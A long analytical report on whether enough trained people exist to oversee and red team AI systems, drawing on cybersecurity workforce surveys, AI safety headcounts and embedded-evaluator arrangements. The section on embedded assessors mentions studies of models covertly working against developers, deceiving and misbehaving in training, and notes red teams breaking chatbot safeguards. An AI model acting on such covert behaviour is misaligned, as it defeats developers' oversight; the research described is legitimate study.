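Companies hand simple cases to AI first, but beginners learn from those cases. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026) reports a survey of 947 people, mostly security leaders. Among organizations whose roles had changed, 32% reported reductions among security analysts, followed by threat intelligence analysts (26%) and incident responders (22%). Future leaders of the profession have traditionally trained in these jobs.

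The losses are probably still modest, since only 16% of organizations reported cutting headcount. James Lyne, the SANS chief executive, worries that talk of replacement could itself deter beginners from learning the basics, "even if that's not the truth", and leave the profession short of experts later. SANS sells security training, so it has an interest in this warning. Jay Bhalodia of Microsoft sees the real risk as "using AI to automate these growth pathways". Among ISC2's respondents, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level roles and 53% said it was creating new entry-level opportunities, so at least 9% must have agreed with both.

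There is more evidence from the wider economy. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers through June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while employment in less exposed occupations had grown by about 10%. Employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

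Most of the difference came from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. If the same holds for oversight, applying a written content policy is more exposed to AI than judging borderline cases, which people learn to do by seeing thousands of them.

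The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) cautions that these patterns don't establish that AI was the cause. The gap shrinks when education is taken into account, some of the trends began before generative AI was in wide use, and the estimates are larger in the payroll sample than in national surveys. Other studies find less evidence that AI reduces junior hiring. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) describes research in which the link between AI and reduced junior hiring weakens once remote work is taken into account, although the gap in the payroll data survives a similar control. It also cites a study of job postings in 110 economies, where vacancies in AI-exposed occupations declined but junior ones did not decline significantly more than senior ones. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*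 (2026) cites Danish research that found no early-career decline specific to workplaces that adopted AI, and another study that linked adoption of the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

In an experiment, Rost and Stephany asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity. Some read that the tasks were standardized, others that they required judgment and knowledge of the context. Managers in the second group were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. They also placed slightly more importance on human oversight of the AI's output, by 0.15 points. The managers were responding to an imagined case, but their answers suggest that an entry-level job is safer from replacement by AI if it includes some difficult work from the start.

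An oversight team can run short of trained people whatever happens in the wider labor market, because its own choices determine who gets to practice. Suppose the chatbot company employs 20 specialists for escalated cases and four of them leave each year. It can easily promote four replacements from 92 reviewers. If AI closes most of the flags and only 22 reviewers remain, the company has to promote almost one in five of them every year or compete for outside hires, and SANS found expert posts the hardest to fill.

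Trainees would learn more from an archive of difficult cases that specialists have already decided than from the sample checks, where all but about three of the 1,400 cases each week are false alarms. They would decide each archived case themselves, then compare their decision with the specialist's reasons. The company can build that archive only while it still has specialists with time to write their reasons down.

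## Reading the cybersecurity workforce studies

Companies that must hire oversight specialists from outside often look to cybersecurity, where people already know how to attack systems and investigate alerts. The profession also has more workforce statistics than the other three labor pools. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) contains the best-known figure, a worldwide shortage of 4.8 million cybersecurity workers in 2024, when about 5.5 million people worked in the field.

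The figure does not count empty jobs. If it did, nearly half the posts in the profession would be vacant, and anyone hiring AI security staff could expect few candidates and high salaries. Other evidence from the same period shows employers cutting budgets and advertising fewer jobs.

### How ISC2 calculated the gap

A workforce gap is the number of staff that organizations say they need minus the number there are. Nobody keeps a global register of either, so ISC2 estimated both, in four steps:

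1. In April and May 2024, ISC2 and the research firm Forrester surveyed 15,852 people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces. The answers covered, among much else, how many security staff their organizations had and how short of staff they were.
2. ISC2 combined the staff numbers with government counts of American businesses of each size. If firms of a certain size averaged two security workers and there were 50,000 such firms, for example, they would account for 100,000 workers. It also used outside estimates, which it adjusted to fit its own definition, and projections from earlier years.
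3. The American result became the baseline for other countries, most of which had no reliable outside estimates. Business data for these came mainly from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries.
4. ISC2 estimated the American gap in a similar way, extended it to the rest of the world, and used this formula:

gap = (staff wanted over the next 12 months − current staff) − (people entering the field − people leaving it)

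In a hypothetical country, 100,000 people work in security and employers say they want 150,000. If 12,000 people will enter the field during the year and 5,000 will leave, the gap is 50,000 minus 7,000, or 43,000.

For 2024 the calculation gave a gap of 4,763,963 people and a workforce of 5,468,173, though the method can't support that much precision. The gap was 19.1% larger than in 2023, so the 2023 gap was about 4.0 million. Adding that year's workforce of about 5.5 million gives 9.5 million, which matches ISC2's estimate of the total number of workers needed in 2023, as reported in Security Management's *Mind the Gaps*. The workforce grew by 8.7% between 2022 and 2023, but by only 0.1%, or roughly 5,000 people, in 2024, while the gap grew by more than 760,000.

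The gap could grow so quickly in a year of almost no hiring because ISC2's formula counts the workers organizations need "regardless of whether or not those organizations currently have the funds". A hiring freeze therefore doesn't reduce the gap. A layoff can increase it, even though the dismissed worker is now looking for a job, because the employer has one fewer worker and still wants as many as before. In the 2024 survey, 25% of respondents reported layoffs in their cybersecurity departments and 37% reported budget cuts. North America's cybersecurity workforce shrank by 2.7%.

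The 4.8 million gap and the 5.5 million workforce also cover different countries. ISC2 included China and India in the gap but left them out of the workforce for lack of reliable data, so comparing the two numbers makes the share of missing workers look too large.

Who answered the survey also matters. About 46% of respondents were American, a quarter had no influence over hiring, and 13% spent less than a quarter of their working week on security. An overworked analyst can describe the workload well but may know little about how many colleagues the organization would pay for.

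### Why the series stopped

ISC2 (2025) released its next study on December 4, 2025, without an estimate of the workforce gap. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) explains in a research note that ISC2 left the estimate out because respondents in 2024 and 2025 had put the need for critical skills ahead of the need for more people. Of 16,029 respondents, 59% reported critical or significant skills needs, up from 44% a year earlier. The share who thought they had the right number of staff rose from 30% to 34%.

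This doesn't fully explain the decision, because in 2024, 64% of respondents already believed that skills gaps could do more harm than a staffing shortage, and ISC2 published a workforce gap anyway. In the note, ISC2 doesn't call the old method wrong, and it acknowledges that teams still report shortages. The gap estimate may have become hard to defend after it rose by a fifth in a year of layoffs, but that is a guess, and ISC2 has not said so.

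ISC2 wrote of "skills gaps" in 2024 and "skills needs" in 2025. If the wording of the questions changed in the same way, that could explain part of the rise in the skills figure from 44% to 59%. Respondents also attributed some skills shortages to a lack of money. In 2025, 30% said they couldn't find people with the right skills, 29% lacked the budget to hire enough people, and 10% could find the right people but couldn't afford them.

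No 2026 edition seemed to be out by December 5, 2026, a year after the last one.

### Two other surveys

The 2026 SANS survey described earlier had a similar result. SANS Institute asked organizations which was the greater problem, "not having the right staff" or "not enough staff", and 60% chose the first. The gap between the two answers had been only four points a year earlier. Rob Lee, SANS's head of research, said that talk of millions of unfilled jobs "misses the more fundamental problem". But because organizations had to choose one answer, the survey doesn't show how large either problem is.

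Some other changes SANS reported are hard to believe. The share of organizations whose hiring was affected by regulation rose from 40% to 95% in one year. New rules such as the EU's NIS2 security directive explain some of that, but a jump that large suggests that the respondents or the questions also changed.

ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security managers, surveys its field every year. The figures here are from the 2025 edition, although ISACA has since published a 2026 edition (ISACA, *Sizing up the State of Cyber*, 2026). ISACA (2025) reported that 65% of cybersecurity teams had unfilled positions and 55% were understaffed, down from 61% in 2024 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Two-Thirds of Organizations Have Unfilled Cybersecurity Positions*). Hiring took three to six months for 38% of respondents filling entry-level jobs and 39% of those filling more senior ones.

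ISACA also asked about retraining. Almost half of respondents (46%) said that most of their security staff had come from outside the field, but only 29% of organizations were training other employees to move into security, down from 41% a year earlier. Employers desperate for staff would probably do more retraining, since it had evidently worked before. The most likely explanation is that they had less money for it.

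### What employers advertise

Job advertisements are a useful check on surveys because an employer that needs someone and has the money will usually advertise. For CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), the staffing company sorted American postings by the work they described, using data without duplicate listings:

| January to September | US cybersecurity postings |
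|---|---|
| 2023 | 273,498 |
| 2024 | 244,911 |
| 2025 | 320,210 |
| 2026 | 235,786 |

The 2026 total of US cybersecurity job postings was 26.4% lower than the year before. However, Zorz (2026), in *The cyber talent shortage?*, points out that 2025 was unusually strong and that the fall from 2024 was only about 4%. Coker (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*, reported that postings in the three quarters of 2026 stayed within 1.5% of one another, so demand may have settled at a lower level. Postings are an imperfect measure of jobs, because one advertisement may cover several openings and employers fill some jobs without advertising them.

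It is less clear how demand for AI skills has changed. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) reports that 28.5% of cybersecurity postings in the G7 countries required AI skills from October 2025 to March 2026, up from 14.2% a year earlier. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of technology and recruitment companies that Cisco founded, published this analysis as Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026). CyberSN found that the share of postings mentioning AI or machine learning hardly changed, at 14.6% in the first nine months of 2026 and 15.1% in the same months of 2025, although it reached 20% in September.

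The two analyses also differ on the overall market, where the consortium found that cybersecurity postings had risen by 9.5%. They used different job data, countries and months, which could explain much of the gap. Definitions probably don't explain the difference over AI, because CyberSN counted any mention of AI, and more advertisements should mention AI than require AI skills. Until someone reconciles the data, a planner shouldn't assume that demand for AI skills has doubled.

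The two sources agree more closely that employers want experienced people. The consortium found that senior postings grew by 65% between October 2025 and March 2026 and junior ones by 5.9%, which fits the loss of entry-level work to AI discussed above.

### An official estimate from the UK

Official statistics provide a check on these studies because the agencies that produce them have nothing to sell, but they don't always count the right jobs. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, estimates the number of cybersecurity analysts, who are only part of the profession, so ISC2 had to adjust that figure before using it.

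*Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025), produced for the UK government by the research companies Ipsos and Perspective Economics, estimates the country's whole cybersecurity workforce at about 143,000. It calculates an annual gap from the number of jobs the market was likely to add, whereas ISC2 used the number of staff that organizations wanted.

The researchers assumed that demand would grow by 5% in 2025, adding about 7,200 jobs. Another 5,700 people would leave and need replacing, so the field would need 12,900 new people in total. About 9,100 would enter (6,000 graduates, 2,500 people from certification and private training, and 600 apprentices), leaving a shortfall of 3,800.

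| Year of study | ISC2: missing worldwide | UK government: annual shortfall in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 4.0 million | 11,100 |
| 2024 | about 4.8 million | 3,500 |
| 2025 | no estimate | 3,800 |

The UK shortfall fell by three-quarters from 14,100 in 2022, while ISC2's estimate rose. ISC2's gap equaled 87% of its workforce estimate, and the UK's less than 3%. The measures aren't equivalent, since the UK figure covers the shortfall added in one year and ISC2's covers all the workers that organizations lack. But even if none of the shortfalls in the four UK studies had ever been filled, they would total 32,500 people, or 23% of the UK cybersecurity workforce.

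The UK figure is fragile too, because it depends heavily on the growth assumption:

| Assumed growth in demand | UK shortfall in a year |
|---|---|
| 2% | none (a surplus of about 500) |
| 3.4% | about 1,500 |
| 5% (the study's assumption) | 3,800 |
| 11% | about 12,300 |

The last row uses the 2023 to 2024 growth rate of employment at firms selling cybersecurity products and services, which the researchers considered too high for the whole economy. The 3.4% rate is more recent and comes from the UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026), which puts employment at those firms at 69,600 full-time equivalents, up from 67,299 a year before. If cybersecurity employment in the rest of the economy grew no faster, more than half of the estimated shortfall would disappear.

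Estimates of workforce growth can vary widely depending on how a cyber job is defined. ITPro's *‘Really positive signs’* reported an analysis by the security firm Socura in which the number of UK cyber jobs had tripled since 2021, from one professional for every 196 businesses to one for every 68. The government estimated that the workforce grew by only 2% in 2022 and 5% in 2024. The two estimates almost certainly cover different sets of jobs.

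In the UK, completing a cybersecurity course often doesn't lead to a cybersecurity job. Of 6,980 people who finished one, about two-thirds were in full-time work some 18 months later, and only 30% of those, about 1,400 people, worked as cybersecurity professionals. Nearly all the others with full-time jobs had gone into other IT work. Official job categories may miss some security roles, but these figures don't suggest that employers were hiring every trained person they could find.

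### A test for a labor shortage

Economists define a shortage more narrowly than the workforce studies do. For them, a shortage exists when employers want to hire more qualified people at the going wage than are willing to work for it.

If 100 qualified people would work for $100,000 a year and employers can afford to hire 120 at that salary, the shortage is 20 people. Employers who can't fill their posts offer more. At $110,000, perhaps 110 people want the work and employers can afford 110, so the shortage ends. If the same employers said in a survey that they would ideally have 190 staff, the workforce gap would still be 80.

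The test for a shortage is therefore whether wages are rising, especially compared with those of similar workers, and whether vacancies stay open at the going wage. Both signs matter because an employer whose vacancy stays open while pay is flat may be offering too little or asking too much of applicants. In a field where expertise takes years to develop, a real shortage can last a long time even while pay rises.

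| Sign | Evidence for a shortage | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 20% of respondents had a raise of more than 10% (ISC2, 2025) | 57% had a raise of 1% to 9%, and 20% had none (ISC2, 2025) |
| Time to hire | 55% of senior hires take six months or more (SANS, 2026) | Only 4% found entry-level posts the hardest to fill (SANS, 2026) |
| Open posts | 65% of organizations had unfilled positions (ISACA, 2025) | Hard-to-fill vacancies in the UK cyber sector fell from 70% in 2023 to 54% in 2024 (UK government) |
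| Advertising | US postings for AI security engineers more than tripled in 2026 (CyberSN) | US postings fell 26% in 2026 (CyberSN), and UK postings for core cyber roles fell 33% in 2024 (UK government) |

For cybersecurity as a whole, the evidence doesn't point to a shortage of workers in 2025 and 2026. Most raises were ordinary, some were probably below inflation, and employers advertised fewer jobs. Lack of money was also a common reason for empty posts. In ISC2's 2025 study, 33% of respondents said their organizations couldn't afford adequate staffing.

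Experienced staff are harder to hire than beginners, and their posts stay open for months. Among the 62 UK cyber firms with hard-to-fill vacancies, 69% had trouble finding people with three to five years of experience, compared with 32% for beginners. About half of recruitment in that sector came from people already working in cybersecurity, so filling a post at one firm often opens one at another. These figures don't include pay by level of experience, though, so they meet only half of the test.

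### Was the gap ever real?

There is good evidence of a shortage in the early 2020s. The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2023* (2023) counted 160,035 job postings in a year, up 30%. Employers reported 37% of vacancies as hard to fill, down from 44% the year before. The government's estimate of the shortfall, which doesn't depend on how many staff people would like to have, was also largest in 2022. ISC2 found that the workforce was growing in every region at the time, and in 2023 its respondents blamed their staff shortages mainly on being unable to find people. Budgets became the main reason only in 2024. Employers were hiring quickly and still couldn't fill their posts, which is close to what economists call a shortage.

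A defender of the gap can also argue that it includes needed workers whom companies aren't trying to hire, which the wage test misses. When thieves steal customer records from a company, customers bear much of the damage. The company may therefore hire fewer security staff than the public would want, and wages will stay steady because it isn't looking for more. The same argument applies to AI oversight, since the victims of a dangerous user may never have been customers of the AI company.

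The evidence that more staff would prevent breaches is weaker than the reasoning. Among nearly 7,500 respondents to ISC2's 2024 survey who were willing to discuss breaches, 17% said their organization had suffered a serious one in the past year, compared with 22% at organizations with critical or significant skills gaps. But people may rate their team's skills lower after a breach, and a difference in skills doesn't show that more staff would have prevented it. The argument also doesn't support the figure of 4.8 million. Respondents were estimating how many colleagues their organizations needed, and the method didn't test whether that number would have been enough to protect the public, or more than enough.

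The case that the gap was overstated rests mainly on the studies' method, but it is also relevant that their publishers sell certifications and training. ISC2 sells certifications, and 65% of professionals in its 2024 study considered certifications the best way to prove knowledge. It launched an AI Security Academy in November 2026 (ISC2, 2026). *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ISC2 is also recruiting 3,000 volunteers for a pilot exam for its first AI security certification, which it expects in early 2027. ISACA offers credentials in AI audit, AI risk and AI security management, and SANS sells training.

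Counting missing skills instead of missing people doesn't remove this conflict of interest. Reports of a headcount gap encourage newcomers to buy a first certificate, while reports of a skills gap encourage existing staff and their employers to buy more courses. SANS has as much reason to tell employers that their teams lack skills as ISC2 had to tell beginners that there were millions of jobs. This doesn't make either claim false, and employers do value certifications. In the SANS survey, 64% of organizations used them to check skills, more than used any other method.

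CyberSN sells recruitment services and has no obvious interest in reporting a fall in hiring, so its count deserves somewhat more trust. Companies in the AI Workforce Consortium sell AI tools or job advertising, and they gain if employers believe that demand for AI skills is rising fast.

The shortage was probably real in the early 2020s and has since narrowed to experienced workers and some specialties. The 4.8 million figure is not a reliable estimate of its size at any point, and a staffing plan shouldn't use it.

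### What a planner can infer about AI security staff

None of these studies counts AI red teamers. ISC2's survey covers people responsible for cybersecurity at their workplaces, which leaves out most alignment evaluators, contract experts and content reviewers. CyberSN's red teamer category covers the older job of attacking a company's networks and doesn't separate out people who attack AI models. The supply of people able to test an AI system therefore can't be calculated by subtracting one figure in these reports from another.

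"AI skills" is also misleading. AI was the most common skills need in ISC2's 2025 study, named by 41% of respondents. When ISC2 asked which AI skills security professionals needed most, 42% chose using AI to detect and respond to threats, and 39% chose using it to model threats and assess risk. Defending AI models from attack came third, with 35%. Much of the demand is therefore for people who use AI to do ordinary security work, and mentions of AI in job advertisements and résumés can refer to the same thing.

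The nearest thing to a count of AI red teaming and monitoring jobs is CyberSN's category of AI security engineers, who protect AI systems. Postings rose by 268% in the first nine months of 2026, but only to about 2,400, or 1% of all cybersecurity postings. SANS reported more than 2,500 open advertisements for similar jobs on a single day in March 2026, so the two sources must define the job or count advertisements differently. The market is small by either count, and one large AI company hiring a few hundred of these engineers would noticeably change it.

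Conventional testers are probably easier to find than they were. Postings for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, fell by nearly half compared with 2025, according to Zorz. CyberSN found that postings for red teamers fell by 12% between the second and third quarters of 2026. These declines may mean that more testers are looking for work and would consider AI red teaming. They may also mean that AI tools now do some of the testing, in which case the people looking for work are those whose skills AI has replaced. An AI company that recruits from this group should test candidates on AI systems before hiring them, because experience with networks doesn't guarantee that they can red team AI.

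AI security staff are hard to count partly because employers don't agree on what the jobs are. In October 2026, ISC2 announced a Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to help define them. Its chief executive, Scott Beale, told Poireault (2026), in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI*, that a bank and a hospital would describe such a job very differently. The coalition plans to bring together employers, human resources managers, security chiefs, standards bodies and governments. It will produce toolkits to help employers describe and fill the jobs, but won't write new standards. The first toolkits are due by spring 2027, and anyone will be able to use them.

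If many employers adopt the same descriptions, someone could eventually count these jobs accurately. But Beale also expects ISC2's own certification to help define the roles, so the organization that describes the job will also sell the qualification for it. *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (Axios, 2026) reports that the certification is for people with some cybersecurity experience and may also attract AI professionals who need to learn security. Neither the coalition nor the certification is likely to cover the reviewers who read flagged conversations, because that isn't a cybersecurity job. Beale called future hiring needs uncertain, a description that fits the evidence better than any of the large numbers.

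A planner can still use the hiring times. If the hypothetical chatbot company employs 20 specialists, loses four a year and needs six months to replace each one, two posts will be empty on average. To keep 20 people at work, it needs to budget for 22 posts or start recruiting six months before each expected departure.

For most other purposes, the company will learn more from its own vacancies than from any global survey. Suppose it advertises 12 posts for AI security testers. If 60 qualified people apply at the going salary and it fills every post in two months, it has no shortage. If eight of the 12 people it chooses turn it down for better-paid jobs elsewhere, its salary is too low. If only five qualified people apply even though it pays more than its competitors, the skill is scarce, and training its existing staff may be the quickest way to get it.

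## Finding people with expert judgment

A reviewer who knows the company's rules can decide most flagged cases. A few also require specialist knowledge, such as whether a set of laboratory instructions would work or what a phrase implies in a particular dialect. Red teaming requires such knowledge more often, because testers have to think of a harm before they can look for it.

### How many AI safety specialists there are

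Stephen McAleese has made the most detailed public count of people who work full time on AI safety. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents do technical research and about 500 work in policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

The count covers 70 technical organizations, 67 of them still active, and 49 non-technical ones. For each, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published research, then made an informed guess at the number of staff. The guesses are weakest for the large AI companies, where McAleese included only teams that work on safety full time. McAleese estimated 30 people at Google DeepMind, for example, but one reader thought there were more than 40. Other readers pointed out one organization listed twice and some that were missing.

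One reader also noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years keep rising. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the newer data show more than 100. The reader concluded that the current number might be 50% to 100% higher than McAleese's estimate, or 900 to 1,200. But part of the rise comes from a simpler method, which assumes that every organization has been its present size since it was founded. This inflates the estimates for early years and doesn't affect the one for 2025.

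I found no reliable count for 2026, and neither did *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what employers and training programs had published by late April. If the number of technical staff has kept growing at McAleese's rate of 21% a year, there are about 730 now. The careers organization 80,000 Hours uses a wider definition that includes researchers at the big labs and universities, and puts the number at "several thousand people," according to *Safety Research & Resources*.

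None of these totals measures how many people can test a model. The 600 include people who study the inner workings of neural networks and have never evaluated a product. The number who could lead an evaluation of a new model without supervision is probably in the low hundreds, but that is a guess.

The UK's AI Security Institute may be the largest public employer of such experts. It had roughly 100 staff in May 2026, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The British government has put £360 million (about $480 million) into the institute, while its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to get about $10 million in 2026. The newspaper gave no period for the British sum, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. At an assumed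 $250,000 a year for each employee, the American budget would pay for only 40 people.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced models, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Even at $500,000 per person per year, including computing, that would pay for about 142 person-years of work. Money is probably not the main limit on growth for an organization like this.

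### Why supervision limits growth

MATS Research, which trains people for AI safety careers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They said the field had many talented beginners but too few senior people to supervise them. Even organizations with money held back on hiring, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers.

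An invented team of 10 senior researchers shows how this works. Each has 30 productive hours a week, and each junior takes up five hours of a senior's time:

| Juniors per senior | Juniors on the team | Hours a week the seniors have left for their own research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 3 | 30 | 150 |
| 5 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 60 | 0 |

Suppose the team settles on three juniors per senior and has 10 seniors and 30 juniors. Juniors need three years before they can supervise others, so 10 of them qualify each year. If four of those stay, six leave and two of the original seniors also leave, the team ends the year with 12 seniors and room for 36 juniors, which is 20% growth. A bigger budget for junior salaries would not have made it grow faster. If all 10 had stayed, the team would have 18 seniors and room for 54 juniors, which is 80% growth. The team could also hire seniors from outside,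 but that mostly moves the shortage to another team.

The number of people in training makes the problem look worse. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* forecasts that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. If that held for every program, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join a field that McAleese estimated at 1,100 people the year before.

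Those numbers can't all be right, since the field has been growing by about 20% to 30% a year. Some people probably attend more than one fellowship, McAleese's total is probably too low, and, according to the review, MATS may place more of its graduates than other programs do. Even so, many of this year's fellows probably won't find a job in the field.

The interview findings are impressions from 23 conversations, and MATS depends on donors who want to know what the field lacks. But a training program has little to gain from reporting that employers can't absorb its graduates, so that finding is easier to believe. The review reaches the same conclusion but adds only weak support, because it relies heavily on publications by MATS and a few others. Some larger organizations told MATS that internal headcount rules, rather than a lack of available supervisors, kept them from hiring.

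AI may make people with expert judgment harder to find. MATS's interviewees said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed AI-written code, while juniors often accept it and someone has to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people to carry out experiments and more people with "research taste", the ability to tell which questions are worth working on. For now, the same senior staff also have to supervise the AI's work.

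Organizations respond by hiring only people who need little guidance. Because a bad hire takes up scarce supervision time, they rely most on their own experience working with a candidate or on a trusted colleague's recommendation. This is sensible for each employer, but it favors people who already know someone in the field. Members of a red team recruited this way will tend to have the same blind spots.

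Some interviewees wanted longer trials than the usual three-month fellowship, which they found too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials used only to assess candidates, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people. The increase is closer to three times, since a supervisor with three places could see 39 people a year instead of 12. That is still a large gain for an employer that wants to look beyond its own contacts.

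Another way to get more supervision is to hire people who are good at it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that a good research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher, and that such managers are among the hardest people to find. In the invented team, a manager who took over two of the five hours of weekly supervision for each of 15 juniors would free 30 hours of the seniors' time a week, as much as one more senior has.

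### What employers find hardest to hire

*What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations, sounds more encouraging to newcomers. Barnes reported that one to three years of relevant experience and a short course or fellowship could be enough for many posts. This mostly fits the MATS interviews, because Barnes made an exception for technical AI research. The article is also advice to job seekers from 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to apply.

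Age and experience are poor guides to expert judgment, even in technical work. Xander Davies, who leads the red team at the UK's AI Security Institute, was 25 when The New York Times visited in May. His team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

Barnes's respondents had the most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. Most of these searches require a combination of attributes. Many people speak Mandarin and a fair number can evaluate a model, but few can do both. This affects public evaluators most, since some government posts require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree. A European body that needs technical staff in Brussels therefore chooses from a small part of an already small field.

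People who know both security and AI are also scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI labs' openings on the 80,000 Hours job board called for information security skills, but found very few programs that train people in AI security. Since conventional penetration testers are probably easier to find than they used to be, an AI company may do better to hire one and teach them how models fail than to wait for someone who already knows both. The review describes how long the demand will last as uncertain, given how good models such as Anthropic's Mythos have become at hacking.

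Training programs help less with the engineers who build safeguards into a product. MATS found that the leading AI companies treat this work as a separate job from safety research and staff it mostly with their own engineers. A safeguard has to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions, and people outside those companies have no way to practice that.

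### The few people who evaluate from inside

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise in how tests of advanced models can go wrong and shouldn't hold equity in the company. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

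Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) stressed, but it can require redactions. Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose when redactions affected them. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers.

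METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore depend on how a handful of people weighed material that nobody else outside the company can check. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had fewer such gaps. The only redactions that mattered to its conclusions were those noted in the report.

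OpenAI's four embedded assessors have narrower assignments:

| Assessor | What its staff examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly the monitoring systems |
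| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behavior such as deception |

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. The descriptions come from Transluce and from the announcements collected in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but researchers told NPR that the arrangement fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee contacts Apollo's team without OpenAI's prior approval, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects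 to deepen the relationships over time.

Access to employees matters for the quality of the work because they can tell outsiders what to look for. A team that can't read internal discussions will spend some of its time finding out what the staff already know, which is a significant loss for six people with four months. Before its own pilot began, Apollo Research warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources or their findings have little influence.

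The two team sizes made public, METR's at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI, add up to 12 people. If five AI companies each hosted two permanent teams of six, the 60 people would be a tenth of McAleese's 600 technical researchers. Nearly all of them would have to be senior, because they would work among another company's staff with little help. If only a third of the 600 were that experienced, the teams would take about 30% of the experienced researchers. Either other safety research would lose supervisors, or the teams would include people who were still learning.

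Independence is also harder to secure because so few organizations are qualified. METR evaluates both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo had already run joint studies with OpenAI. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment resembled contract work, and noted a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. None of this proves bias, and familiarity with a company's systems makes an evaluator faster. But an evaluator that lost its access would have few other companies to study, and it would be hard to replace if a company disliked its findings.

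Small evaluators also need staff for work other than evaluation, such as security. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that handles several rivals' unreleased models needs its own security specialists, and it has to recruit them from the same labor market as the AI companies.

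### Crowdworkers, subject experts and security specialists

The strongest argument for crowdworkers is the volume of material they can produce. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four widely used collections of red-teaming material. HH-RLHF, from 2022, has about 38,000 human-produced comparisons, while HarmBench has about 2,400 test cases and AdvBench only 500. Volume helps in measuring how often a model gives answers that anyone would recognize as offensive. AI attackers can now supply that volume, which weakens the case for hiring large crowds.

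Subject experts find problems that other testers don't know to look for. The 2026 study of 20 red teamers described earlier, *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, cites research in which medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked. It also cites an experiment in which people from a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This disagreement would change a test's outcome even if both groups had typed identical prompts.

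The study took the idea further by asking people from a stereotyped group to do the attacking. The 20 participants were students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many employers and others treat as inferior. The researchers chose them from 117 volunteers, excluding seven whose answers suggested a risk of renewed trauma. Participants got 20 minutes of training and a sheet of sample prompts, then tried to get an AI system of their choice to express the stereotype. Most chose ChatGPT.

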